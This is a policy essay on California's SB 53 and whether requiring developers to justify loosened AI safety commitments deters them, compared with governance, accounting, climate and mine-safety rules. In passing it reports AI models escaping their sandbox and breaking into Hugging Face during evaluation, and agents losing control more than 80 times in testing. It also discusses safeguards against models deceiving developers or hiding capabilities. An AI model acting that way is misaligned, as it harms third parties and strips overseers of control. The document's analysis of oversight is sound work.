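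Employees can also put pressure on a company without resigning. The State of AI describes how public comments by a serving alignment science lead complicated Anthropic's prospectus. If the company described the danger as starkly as its staff did, it would help hostile lawyers and short sellers. If it used milder language, one of its own experts would be on record contradicting it. That employee was talking about the danger of the technology, not a loosened commitment, but a listed developer would face the same difficulty if a senior researcher publicly rejected its justification for dropping a safeguard.

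Anthropic's employees will also have some formal power, because the prospectus gives them a class of shares that can vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees who opposed loosening a commitment could therefore refuse to help the founders overrule the trust, but employees could also help the founders overrule a trust that wanted stricter commitments.

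## How regulators have responded to loosened commitments

No authority appears to have publicly acted against a developer for publishing looser safety commitments or for giving a poor reason for the change. Officials investigated and sued AI companies over safety in 2026, but nearly always after something had gone wrong. In the one well-documented dispute over whether a developer had followed its safety framework, California's Attorney General declined to comment.

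| What prompted the complaint | Main example | Known official response |
|---|---|---|
| A published loosening | Anthropic removes its pause commitment, February 2026 | None |
| Alleged failure to follow a framework | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | California neither confirms nor denies an investigation |
| A safety incident | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | A letter from 15 attorneys general, an Alabama investigation and a California lawsuit |
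| Harm to users | ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults | Lawsuits by at least eight states |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In its safety report, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

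OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for a model with high cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Fortune (2026) later described them as safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", or wide use of the model inside OpenAI.

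The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, records suspected breaches on a dashboard called Watchtower. It alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own report. Gallagher points out that OpenAI said in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

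OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said, as it had in the safety report, that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it concluded the model didn't need the safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

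Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. The Midas Project also questioned the finding on autonomy, because OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

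OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a deceptive model can do more damage if it can work alone for days. But OpenAI wrote the framework and could have included the second condition. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often favour the party that did not draft it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether courts should read a safety framework the same way.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, it doesn't seem to have announced any action over the release. OpenAI was still addressing misalignment risks and internal deployment model by model in March, when it included a section on them in its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The same question came up again in July, after the Hugging Face incident, when Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had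 properly implemented these safeguards.

### Reinterpreting a commitment instead of revising it

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company change its safety plan as needed. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release to add the condition about autonomy, but it left the text unchanged and explained how it interpreted it.

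Instead of obeying or amending an inconvenient commitment, a developer might be able to reinterpret it lawfully. Because the framework's wording stays the same, the developer can argue that it has made no "material modification" and owes no justification. An Attorney General could respond that adding a condition changes the commitment, whichever document the condition appears in. The statute doesn't settle which reading is right.

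The justification duty may even encourage reinterpretation. In the earlier example, Larkfield's expected loss from amending the framework with a weak reason was 30 without the duty and 72 with it, while its expected loss from quietly ignoring the commitment was 40. Larkfield could instead announce that its promise of outside testing only ever covered models sold to the general public. If there is a 60 percent chance that critics notice, and the claim of ambiguity reduces the resulting loss from 100 to 60, the expected loss is 0.6 × 60, or 36. The duty would therefore change Larkfield's best option from amending the commitment to reinterpreting it.

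OpenAI did publish a reason, but in a report on one model, where people who read only the framework would not find it. Zhu's comparison of framework versions could not detect such a change either, because the framework's text stayed the same. Any count of revisions will therefore understate how often developers loosen their commitments in practice.

Companies can reinterpret even precisely worded commitments, though vague wording makes this easier. xAI said its numerical limit on dishonesty did not cover a coding model, and Google first said its evaluations of an older model covered its updated Deep Think mode. Both companies argued about which models the standard covered without changing the standard.

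Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model's release. Illinois's annual auditors will have to assess them from 2028. It would be simpler to require developers to publish any interpretation they rely on as an amendment to the framework, with reasons. Developers would then gain no advantage by reinterpreting a commitment instead of amending it, and the next version of the framework would show the narrower commitment.

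### Investigations after a safety incident

Officials reacted much faster when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 than they had to any dispute about a framework.

On 3 August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to stop the kind of evaluation that had led to the break-in. They didn't mention SB 53, which only California's Attorney General can enforce, or any revision of a framework. Alabama, one of the 15 states, then opened its own investigation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

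The letter could still produce useful evidence about deterrence. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records on public statements about the incident, its policies for keeping evaluations safe, and any concerns or recommendations about additional safeguards. If those records come out in court, they may show whether managers ever kept a safeguard because they expected trouble if they dropped it.

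California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, and his subpoena followed on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

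California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, in part, that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

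Bonta cites the competition and nuisance laws on the complaint's title page, but not SB 53. The omission doesn't mean he thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53, because California courts let claims under the Unfair Competition Law rest on violations of other statutes. He also had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. A court order and the loss of profits could hurt OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties, and he can bring a nuisance claim without first working out what an ambiguous framework required.

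CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. It could use that power against a company that advertised a safeguard it had stopped using, but would find it harder to show that an openly announced loosening was deceptive. The public accounts do not suggest that a framework revision prompted the inquiry.

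Inquiries like these are expensive even for a company that wins. Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. In the earlier model, such costs belong in C only if a loosening makes an inquiry more likely. Suppose an inquiry would cost Larkfield 500, and dropping outside testing raises the chance of one by 2 percentage points because an incident becomes more likely. That adds 10 to the expected cost. Larkfield would face most of that cost even without a requirement to publish a justification, because the incident would prompt the inquiry.

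An investigation also doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

Officials had more leverage in 2025, when OpenAI was negotiating the terms of its restructuring as a for-profit company with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. Bonta has no such leverage when a developer amends its safety framework. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists "safety will be prioritized" among the concessions he secured.

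### How liability for misleading statements cuts both ways

A developer that gives false reasons for a loosening risks a lawsuit under SB 53 or the older consumer-protection laws, and that risk may last for years. If Larkfield writes that its internal tests have replaced outside testing, and its model later helps someone carry out an attack, an Attorney General can compare that statement with the company's test records. Managers who think ahead might abandon a loosening they could justify only with a claim they doubted.

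But they could also make the claim vaguer, and the complaint against OpenAI may encourage this. Bonta attacks fairly concrete assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, so a lawyer who reads the complaint could reasonably advise a client to describe its safeguards more generally.

Vagueness also helps developers because SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. If a commitment could plausibly mean two things, a developer can defend its claim to have complied by pointing to the weaker one. OpenAI's claim that its framework was ambiguous may have been sincere, but it was also legally useful. If the framework had said that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards "whether or not it can act autonomously", this defence would have failed.

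Liability can also discourage a developer from admitting a mistake. Calvin complained that OpenAI had called the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". An admission could have exposed OpenAI to a penalty, and amending the text after the release could have looked like an admission. The public would probably learn more if the law treated prompt admissions leniently, though developers might then take broken commitments less seriously.

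California could require justifications to include specific information, which would reduce the incentive to give vague reasons while keeping the protection against false ones. A developer might have to say which commitment it loosened, what evidence it relied on, and what now serves the purpose of the old safeguard. A statement such as "Our understanding has evolved" would then not meet the requirement, even if it were true.

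### OpenAI's proposals to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

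The proposals respond to a gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law requires reports only of incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that more work remained.

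None of OpenAI's reported proposals to California concerns framework revisions. The company did not ask the state to define "material modification", set a standard for justifications, require a list of changes or make developers publish their reasons before a change takes effect. It also did not propose rules on reinterpretation, although it is the company best known for reinterpreting its framework under SB 53.

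The request could still limit loosening. If the law required monitoring, neither OpenAI nor its competitors could drop that safeguard just by explaining why. The requirement would be narrow, though, because OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This seems to leave out a model that compromises only its developer's own systems.

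OpenAI may have had several motives for asking California for more regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes its aim to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told him the changes might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

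That cost gives OpenAI a reason to loosen the safeguards later if competitors do without them. By asking California for a law that binds everyone, OpenAI was in effect asking the state to weaken that reason. The request suggests that at least one developer thinks binding rules can do something its own published commitments cannot. It is weak evidence about the justification duty, because OpenAI could support a monitoring rule whether or not it found the duty burdensome.

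### What the lack of action could mean

Officials have taken no action over published loosenings, and the simplest explanation is that none clearly broke the law. SB 53 permits a developer to loosen its framework, and on Anthropic's reading, the law's justification requirement did not apply to the RSP. Even if California's Attorney General disliked the end of the pause commitment, there was no obvious case to bring, so we can infer little from the lack of one about how strictly the state enforces the law.

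xAI's June revision, for which Zhu found no published explanation, is a better test. An Attorney General would not have to judge the quality of xAI's reasons, only whether the duty applied and whether xAI had published any. If xAI had breached the duty and California still did nothing, other developers could conclude that they can safely ignore the duty.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office may have undisclosed investigations. It said in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly, and Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*. But he announced his Hugging Face investigation about a month after the incident and sued within four months. His office has said nothing publicly about GPT-5.3-Codex in ten months, so an active case seems less likely, although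 the office might have raised its concerns with OpenAI privately. Europe's AI Office could also question a signatory about a changelog without telling the public.

SB 53 is also less than a year old, and nobody routinely checks whether developers comply with it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first official figures should arrive in 2027, when the Attorney General must begin reporting each year on whistleblower disclosures, according to the law firm ZwillGen. These reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show that employees are complaining but not which company loosened or ignored a commitment.

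Finally, Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum penalty does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which she says is valued at $730 billion. The Hugging Face lawsuit shows that California will pursue such a company after a serious incident if the state can use stronger laws. This would give a manager deciding whether to drop a safeguard much more reason to worry about incidents than about how the state will receive the justification.

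## What similar rules in other fields have achieved

SB 53's justification duty is less than a year old, but companies in other fields have had to justify some decisions publicly for decades. British listed companies must give reasons when they depart from a governance code, and American companies that switch accounting methods need an auditor to agree with their reasons. Companies that drop a climate target usually don't have to explain why, so their cases show how outsiders treat a broken promise when no law draws attention to it. American mine owners don't have to give reasons either, but since 2010 many have had to disclose their safety records to investors, and their mines became safer.

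### Departing from the British governance code

The Combined Code, introduced in 1998, set out how British listed companies should organise their boards. Its provisions included separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, giving non-executive directors at least a third of the seats, and keeping executives' notice periods to a year or less. A company could depart from any provision if it explained why in its annual report, an approach known as "comply or explain". It was up to shareholders to judge the explanations.

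Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies against eight provisions of the UK corporate governance code, for the period from the end of 1998 to June 2004. Average compliance rose from 76.7 to 91.4 percent, and the share of companies following all eight provisions rose from under 10 percent to 56 percent. The largest increases came where the code was stricter than its predecessor. Compliance rose from 35 to 80 percent on notice periods, and from 57 to 92 percent on having a senior independent director.

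Some of this may be deterrence, since companies that could have kept explaining their noncompliance chose to comply. But the study had no comparison group of British companies outside the code, so it can't separate the code's effect from that of the worldwide attention to governance after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002.

The explanations were poor. The code required a reason for every departure, but companies gave none in 17 percent of cases, a general one in about 60 percent and a specific one in about 20 percent. Reuters gave a general reason in 1999, when it wrote that it considered a senior independent director "to be unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific one, explaining how its longer notice periods helped to protect its intellectual property. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues counted a reason as specific if it contained checkable facts about the company,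 whether or not it made business sense, so 20 percent is a generous estimate of the share of good explanations.

An AI developer that loosens a commitment most resembles a company that followed a provision and then stopped. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one such company in their sample that gave a specific, verifiable reason for anything more than a temporary lapse. Most gave no reason. Companies that had never complied rarely improved a weak explanation and instead repeated it every year until they gave in and complied. This suggests that shareholders cared about compliance and paid little attention to the reasons.

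Share returns support that reading. Companies that complied fully or gave specific reasons for not complying returned about 5 percent a year more than companies that did not comply and gave a vague reason or none. In related work, Arcot and Bruno adjusted for company size and for how the market valued each company's assets, and found a gap of more than 12 percent. If investors had been reading the explanations and marking down companies that gave bad ones, the gap should have closed quickly. The 12 percent gap is suspiciously large, and the calculation doesn't allow for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so I trust the gap's direction more than its size.

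Shareholders in the supermarket chain Morrison tolerated its disregard for the rules until the business got into trouble. For years the company ignored six of the eight provisions and offered weak explanations or none. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, it issued the first profit warning in its history, and three more followed. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. AI regulators have acted similarly so far, doing little when developers published looser safety commitments and a great deal after a break-in.

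*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, still reported frequent use of standard explanations. More recent reviews by Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code and checks how companies use it, are more favourable. The FRC (2025) looked at 100 listed companies and found that those departing from the code increasingly gave clear explanations specific to their circumstances. According to The Accountant, the FRC had also found progress in an earlier review but complained that explanations often lacked clarity and that many companies relied on boilerplate. The FRC has spent years publishing guidance and examples of good explanations, and no official does anything comparable for SB 53.

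The regulator now worries that companies comply too much. The FRC acknowledged in a statement on its latest guidance that companies, investors and advisers had come to regard any departure with suspicion. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better. A former employee of Standard Life Investments makes the same complaint in *From principles to prosperity*, written for the Institute of Directors, and blames the growth of index funds, which own shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to read what each one writes.

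If they are right, having to explain deters British companies from good departures as well as bad ones. In the earlier model, m would be close to zero whatever the reason. In the experiments on presidents, by contrast, a good reason removed most of the penalty. This may be because respondents read the president's reason in a short paragraph, whereas a fund manager has to find a company's reason in an annual report.

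British shareholders can also judge a company against a common standard. People outside the companies wrote the UK's corporate governance code, its provisions are the same for every company, and a company that departs from one must say which. Under SB 53, readers can compare a developer's revised safety framework only with the developer's own previous text.

### Changing an accounting method with an auditor's agreement

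American accounting rules come closest to requiring a justification that someone else checks. Companies can often choose between accepted methods, such as assuming that they sell their oldest stock first or their newest. *Voluntary Changes in Accounting Principle* (Keune, Keune and Quick, 2017) explains that a company may switch only if it can justify the new method as preferable. It must describe the change and the justification in the notes to its accounts. A listed company must also file a "preferability letter", in which its auditor agrees that the new method is preferable in the company's circumstances.

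For Larkfield, the equivalent would be a statement, signed by an outside safety evaluator, that optional testing is better than compulsory testing. Some evaluators would refuse to sign, but others might agree that a particular test was no longer useful, and readers would have more reason to believe them than to believe Larkfield.

Such changes are uncommon. Keune and colleagues collected 1,006 of them from mid-1995 to 2013, or about 53 a year across the American stock market. Their rarity doesn't show that the letter deters companies, because most have no reason to change methods in a given year.

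Managers have still made opportunistic changes, so auditors evidently don't stop all of them. Keune and colleagues cite research in which managers switched accounting methods to stay within the terms of their loans, smooth out earnings or soften poor results. They found almost no evidence that managers did so to raise their own bonuses. Some of this work dates from the early 1970s, but one study on loan terms is from 2003.

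Nobody seems to have measured how many opportunistic changes the letter requirement stops. The review found only two studies of the auditor's role, both from the 1970s, and they only described whether clients of some audit firms changed methods more often than clients of others. A better test may be possible because a rule that took effect for financial years beginning after 15 December 2005 removed the letter requirement for changes in depreciation methods. Researchers could look for a rise in opportunistic changes of that kind, but they would have to account for how the same rule altered the way companies report those changes.

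The 2005 rule also altered how companies had to report most other voluntary changes, and the figures for these are more suggestive. Companies had previously reported the accumulated effect of a change as a single item. Now they generally had to recalculate earlier years as if they had always used the new method. The right-hand column of this table is calculated from Keune and colleagues' figures.

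| Period | Voluntary changes a year | Share that disclosed an effect on income | Changes a year that disclosed an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2001 | 51.3 | 79.1% | 41 |
| 2002–2005 | 60.8 | 65.8% | 40 |
| 2006–2013 | 50.5 | 39.6% | 20 |

The number of changes with a disclosed effect on income halved after the rule. It had barely changed after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened financial reporting in general. Keune and colleagues think managers saw recalculation as an added cost. But part of the fall reflects how the data were collected, because the changes were found through letters and depreciation changes no longer needed one. Companies could also avoid disclosing an effect by showing that recalculation was impracticable.

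Recalculation may have deterred managers by making the consequences of a change plain, or just by being tedious. Accounting firms had predicted fewer changes because readers might mistake a recalculation for the correction of an error, and because of the expense, which deters sensible changes as much as cynical ones.

SB 53 has no similar requirement, but one would be easy to write. Suppose Larkfield has released four models above its biological-weapons threshold, and outside evaluators found serious problems in two of them. Under such a rule, Larkfield would have to state that its new text would have allowed it to release all four without an outside test. A journalist would learn more from that statement than from a page about evolving risks.

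Companies mostly gave respectable, hard-to-dispute reasons for accounting changes. Of 1,528 justifications, 40 percent cited better accounting, such as a truer picture of the business, and 15 percent cited consistency with other companies. Only 9 percent cited a change in the company's business or strategy, although the rules allow voluntary changes largely so that accounts can keep up with changing circumstances. AI developers also tend to cite what their competitors do. Following competitors makes companies' accounts easier to compare, but it can lower safety standards across the AI industry.

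An auditor's agreement means less if the company can choose a lenient auditor. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* presents evidence that companies do this, switching to auditors who let them revise accounting estimates in their own favour. Unlike changes of method, these revisions need no preferability letter, but the temptation to shop for a lenient auditor is the same. Wallace, in *Insights from preferability letters*, also raises the question of how independent auditors are when they write such letters. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI models, and a developer that could pick one, pay it and limit its access would have considerable influence over its conclusions.

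Voluntary changes in accounting methods can be legitimate. FEI Daily's *Changing accounting principles may actually sign strength* describes a study of companies that changed methods after disclosing serious weaknesses in their financial controls. They seemed to be improving their reporting rather than disguising bad results. A developer that rewrites its framework after an incident might deserve the same benefit of the doubt.

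Studies have found inconsistent investor responses to accounting changes. The early studies that Keune and colleagues review mostly found no response. Later ones found that shares tended to do badly after changes that raised reported income, though one found this only over the following five years. A 2007 study again found no response. *Voluntary accounting changes and analyst following* (2015) found that companies that changed methods between 1994 and 2008 had fewer analysts covering them. The change may have put analysts off, or companies that change methods may attract fewer analysts anyway.

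Some lenders have a more practical solution. Their loan contracts ignore voluntary accounting changes when testing whether the borrower has kept to the terms, so a borrower can't escape a breach by switching methods. According to research that Keune and colleagues cite, borrowers pay substantially higher interest for contracts that do count such changes. A large customer could protect itself similarly, with a contract that holds Larkfield to the framework in force when they signed. Larkfield could still loosen its public framework, but its obligations to that customer would stay the same. The price it charged for the clause would show how much it valued its freedom to change.

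### Climate targets that failed or vanished

Climate targets, unlike accounting methods, resemble safety commitments in that a company sets its own goal, wins praise for it and can abandon it later, while most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020 and had reported their targets to CDP, a nonprofit that surveys businesses about the climate. Jiang and colleagues classed a target as "failed" if the company reported in 2021 that it had missed it, and as "disappeared" if the company kept answering the survey but stopped mentioning the target before reaching it.

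| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Between three and four times as many companies stopped mentioning their targets as reported missing them. Some of those that stopped had adopted a more ambitious target for a later year. But of the companies that stopped mentioning a target for total emissions, 63 percent would have missed it. Jiang and colleagues also found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that reported a failure to CDP, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure.

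Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, the tone of its environmental press coverage, its environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. Jiang and colleagues checked whether outsiders had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or had forgiven companies because of the pandemic or because their targets were ambitious, but none of these explained the result. Companies therefore lost little by missing their targets, even though setting them had earned better press and higher environmental ratings.

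The three failures that reached the press, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, are the part of the study most relevant to a justification duty. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Headlines mentioned the failures at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, whose shares did 5.8 and 4.2 percent worse than expected over the following two weeks or so. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. The pattern fits the idea that publicity can hurt a company, though two companies' shares could have done badly for many other reasons. It also suggests that companies that admit failures attract the publicity, which gives others a reason to keep quiet.

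A law that forces every company to own up could remove that disadvantage. But targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it in public. Companies in other countries may also have been more likely to claim success falsely. The disclosure laws required general environmental reporting rather than a reason for each abandoned target, so this evidence doesn't show that a justification duty would fail. It does show the importance of closing off less visible ways to abandon a commitment. An AI developer might, for example, reinterpret a commitment or move it into a voluntary document that the statute doesn't cover.

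The counts depend on what companies chose to tell CDP. For *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) built a separate database from the public reports of almost 3,000 American companies and found substantial omissions in CDP's data, especially in recent years. Some targets that disappeared from the survey may have survived in a company's own reports. That would lower the share of targets that vanished, but it wouldn't explain why the press overlooked 85 of the 88 admitted failures.

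Keeping a record of withdrawals takes little effort. The Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets, used to delete companies from its public list when they failed to submit a target in time. *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* reports that since February 2023 the initiative has kept them on the list with the label "commitment removed". A watchdog could label dropped safety commitments in the same way.

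### Companies that abandoned climate goals openly

BP is the best-known case of an open retreat. In February 2023 it lowered its promised cut in oil and gas production by 2030 from 40 percent to 25 percent. Its share price rose significantly despite considerable criticism. *Behind schedule* (Aldy, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) attributes the rise mainly to the soaring profits BP announced at the same time, and reports little evidence of a backlash against retreating companies in general.

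Many investors may have preferred the weaker target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements of new climate targets and found that share prices fell on average, and fell further when the company's plans were more credible. Their earlier study of the 2020 targets found no significant reaction to announcements, but it could test only 90 companies. If investors treat a believable promise as an expense, they have little reason to punish a company for withdrawing it. The same could be true of a promise to delay an AI model.

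Shareholders who objected to BP's direction became more effective once they had something to vote on. In April 2025, 24.3 percent voted against re-electing the chairman, Helge Lund, and some complained that BP had given them no vote on its revised climate strategy. According to Manifest's *Nearly a quarter of BP of investors vote against re-election of chair* (2025), it was the largest protest against a director of an FTSE 100 company in five years. Lund kept his seat, and World Oil's *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote* reports that BP was also under pressure from investors who wanted more oil and gas.

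A year later, BP asked shareholders to release it from two climate disclosure obligations they had imposed in earlier votes. BP argued before the vote that new climate disclosure laws had "largely superseded" the obligations, according to AJ Bell's *BP shareholders reject management bid to cut climate impact reporting*. The proposal needed 75 percent of the vote and got 47 percent, according to Capital Brief's *BP leadership suffers defeat as shareholders revolt over climate transparency*. Some investors explained their votes in a database run by PRI, a responsible investment network. One wanted to keep wording that tied BP's reporting to the Paris Agreement, and another feared that BP would become less open about its finances and strategy.

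BP's shareholders read the justification, found it inadequate and stopped the change, which they could do because BP needed their consent. BP did not need their consent when it weakened its production target in 2023, and the criticism had no visible effect. Under SB 53, AI developers likewise never need such consent to loosen their safety commitments.

Elsewhere, some companies still retreat quietly from their climate targets. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* (2026) reports that a handful of American companies have revised or removed targets, and that many left them out of their latest reports without a clear explanation. Several investors told the group, a coalition that presses large emitters to cut emissions, that they would look harder at such companies. One said that adjusting a target to new conditions would be reasonable but that removing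 it raised questions about how the company managed risk. These investors already care about the climate and were only stating their intentions, so their comments are weak evidence that such companies will lose money.

OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets* (2026) reports PwC's estimate that 82 percent of disclosing companies kept or accelerated their climate targets in 2025. That figure would not include companies that had quietly stopped disclosing. Still, it shows that commitments can survive without a justification duty, so a developer that keeps its framework intact under SB 53 may not be doing so because of the law.

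### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Disclosure measurably changed conduct in American mining. In 2010, after an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, Congress required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to put their safety records in their financial reports. These records include citations for serious violations, proposed fines and deaths. Anyone could already look them up on a government website, so the law only moved them to where investors were likely to see them.

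*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not. Citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the comparison mines. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, fell by about 0.9 percent.

The comparison controls for anything that affected all mines equally, such as general alarm after the explosion. It controls less well for anything that particularly affected listed owners. Inspectors might have watched them more closely, or the owners might have become more reluctant to record minor injuries. Even so, the comparison is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, and this is the only one of the four bodies of research that links a disclosure rule to less harm.

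The result supports one part of the case for SB 53. Showing existing information to the right readers can change what companies do, so a justification duty can be useful even if it reveals nothing new. A developer's policy page is a poor place for the justification, though. Now that Anthropic is listed, a rule could require the company to describe any loosening in its quarterly report, where investors and their lawyers would see it.

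The rest of the comparison is less favourable. Mine owners report figures that are defined the same way at every mine, and government inspectors issue the citations. Federal law sets safety standards that an owner can't relax by publishing an explanation. Mine injuries are also common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes. The nearest equivalent would be a count of near misses, such as a developer losing control of its agents during testing. If every large developer had to publish that count each quarter, using the same definition, readers could see whether it rose after a developer loosened its commitments.

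### Which of these conditions SB 53 meets

| Rule or practice | Main readers | Can readers measure performance? | Must reasons come before the change? | Does an outsider check the reasons? | Is there a minimum standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British governance code | Shareholders | Compliance is easy to check | No | Shareholders may, but rarely do | Broad principles only |
| American accounting changes | Investors, lenders and regulators | Yes, in dollars | Before the company files accounts using the new method | Yes, the auditor | Yes, accepted accounting principles |
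| Climate targets | Rating agencies, investors and the press | Yes, though companies mostly report their own figures | Usually no reasons required | Usually not | Depends on the country |
| Mine-safety records | Investors | Yes, in citations and injuries | No reasons required | Not applicable, but inspectors issue the citations | Yes, federal safety law |
| SB 53 | The public | Rarely | No, up to 30 days afterwards | No | No |

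SB 53 clearly meets only one of the conditions, that people outside the company can read the disclosure. Even on that condition it is weaker than the mining rule, which puts the information in a document investors already use. It is stronger than the treatment of climate targets in two ways, because a developer must publish a reason for a material change and can be penalized if the reason is false. Those two requirements should make it harder for a developer to drop a covered commitment unnoticed.

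Mining and accounting have the strongest rules in the table. Both combine figures that outsiders can compare, a professional or official check, and a legal minimum. Because these conditions occur together, the research can't show which matters most. Even with all three in place, managers still made self-serving accounting changes with an auditor's agreement. The legal minimum at least limited the damage, because the company had to choose another method that the rules accepted, whereas Larkfield can replace outside testing with whatever it likes.

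The timing of the reasons is the least tested condition. Only BP's 2026 proposal clearly presented a justification to people who could reject the proposal, and their power to reject it was what mattered. If a rule made Larkfield publish its reasons a month before a change, critics would have time to object, but management could still go ahead.

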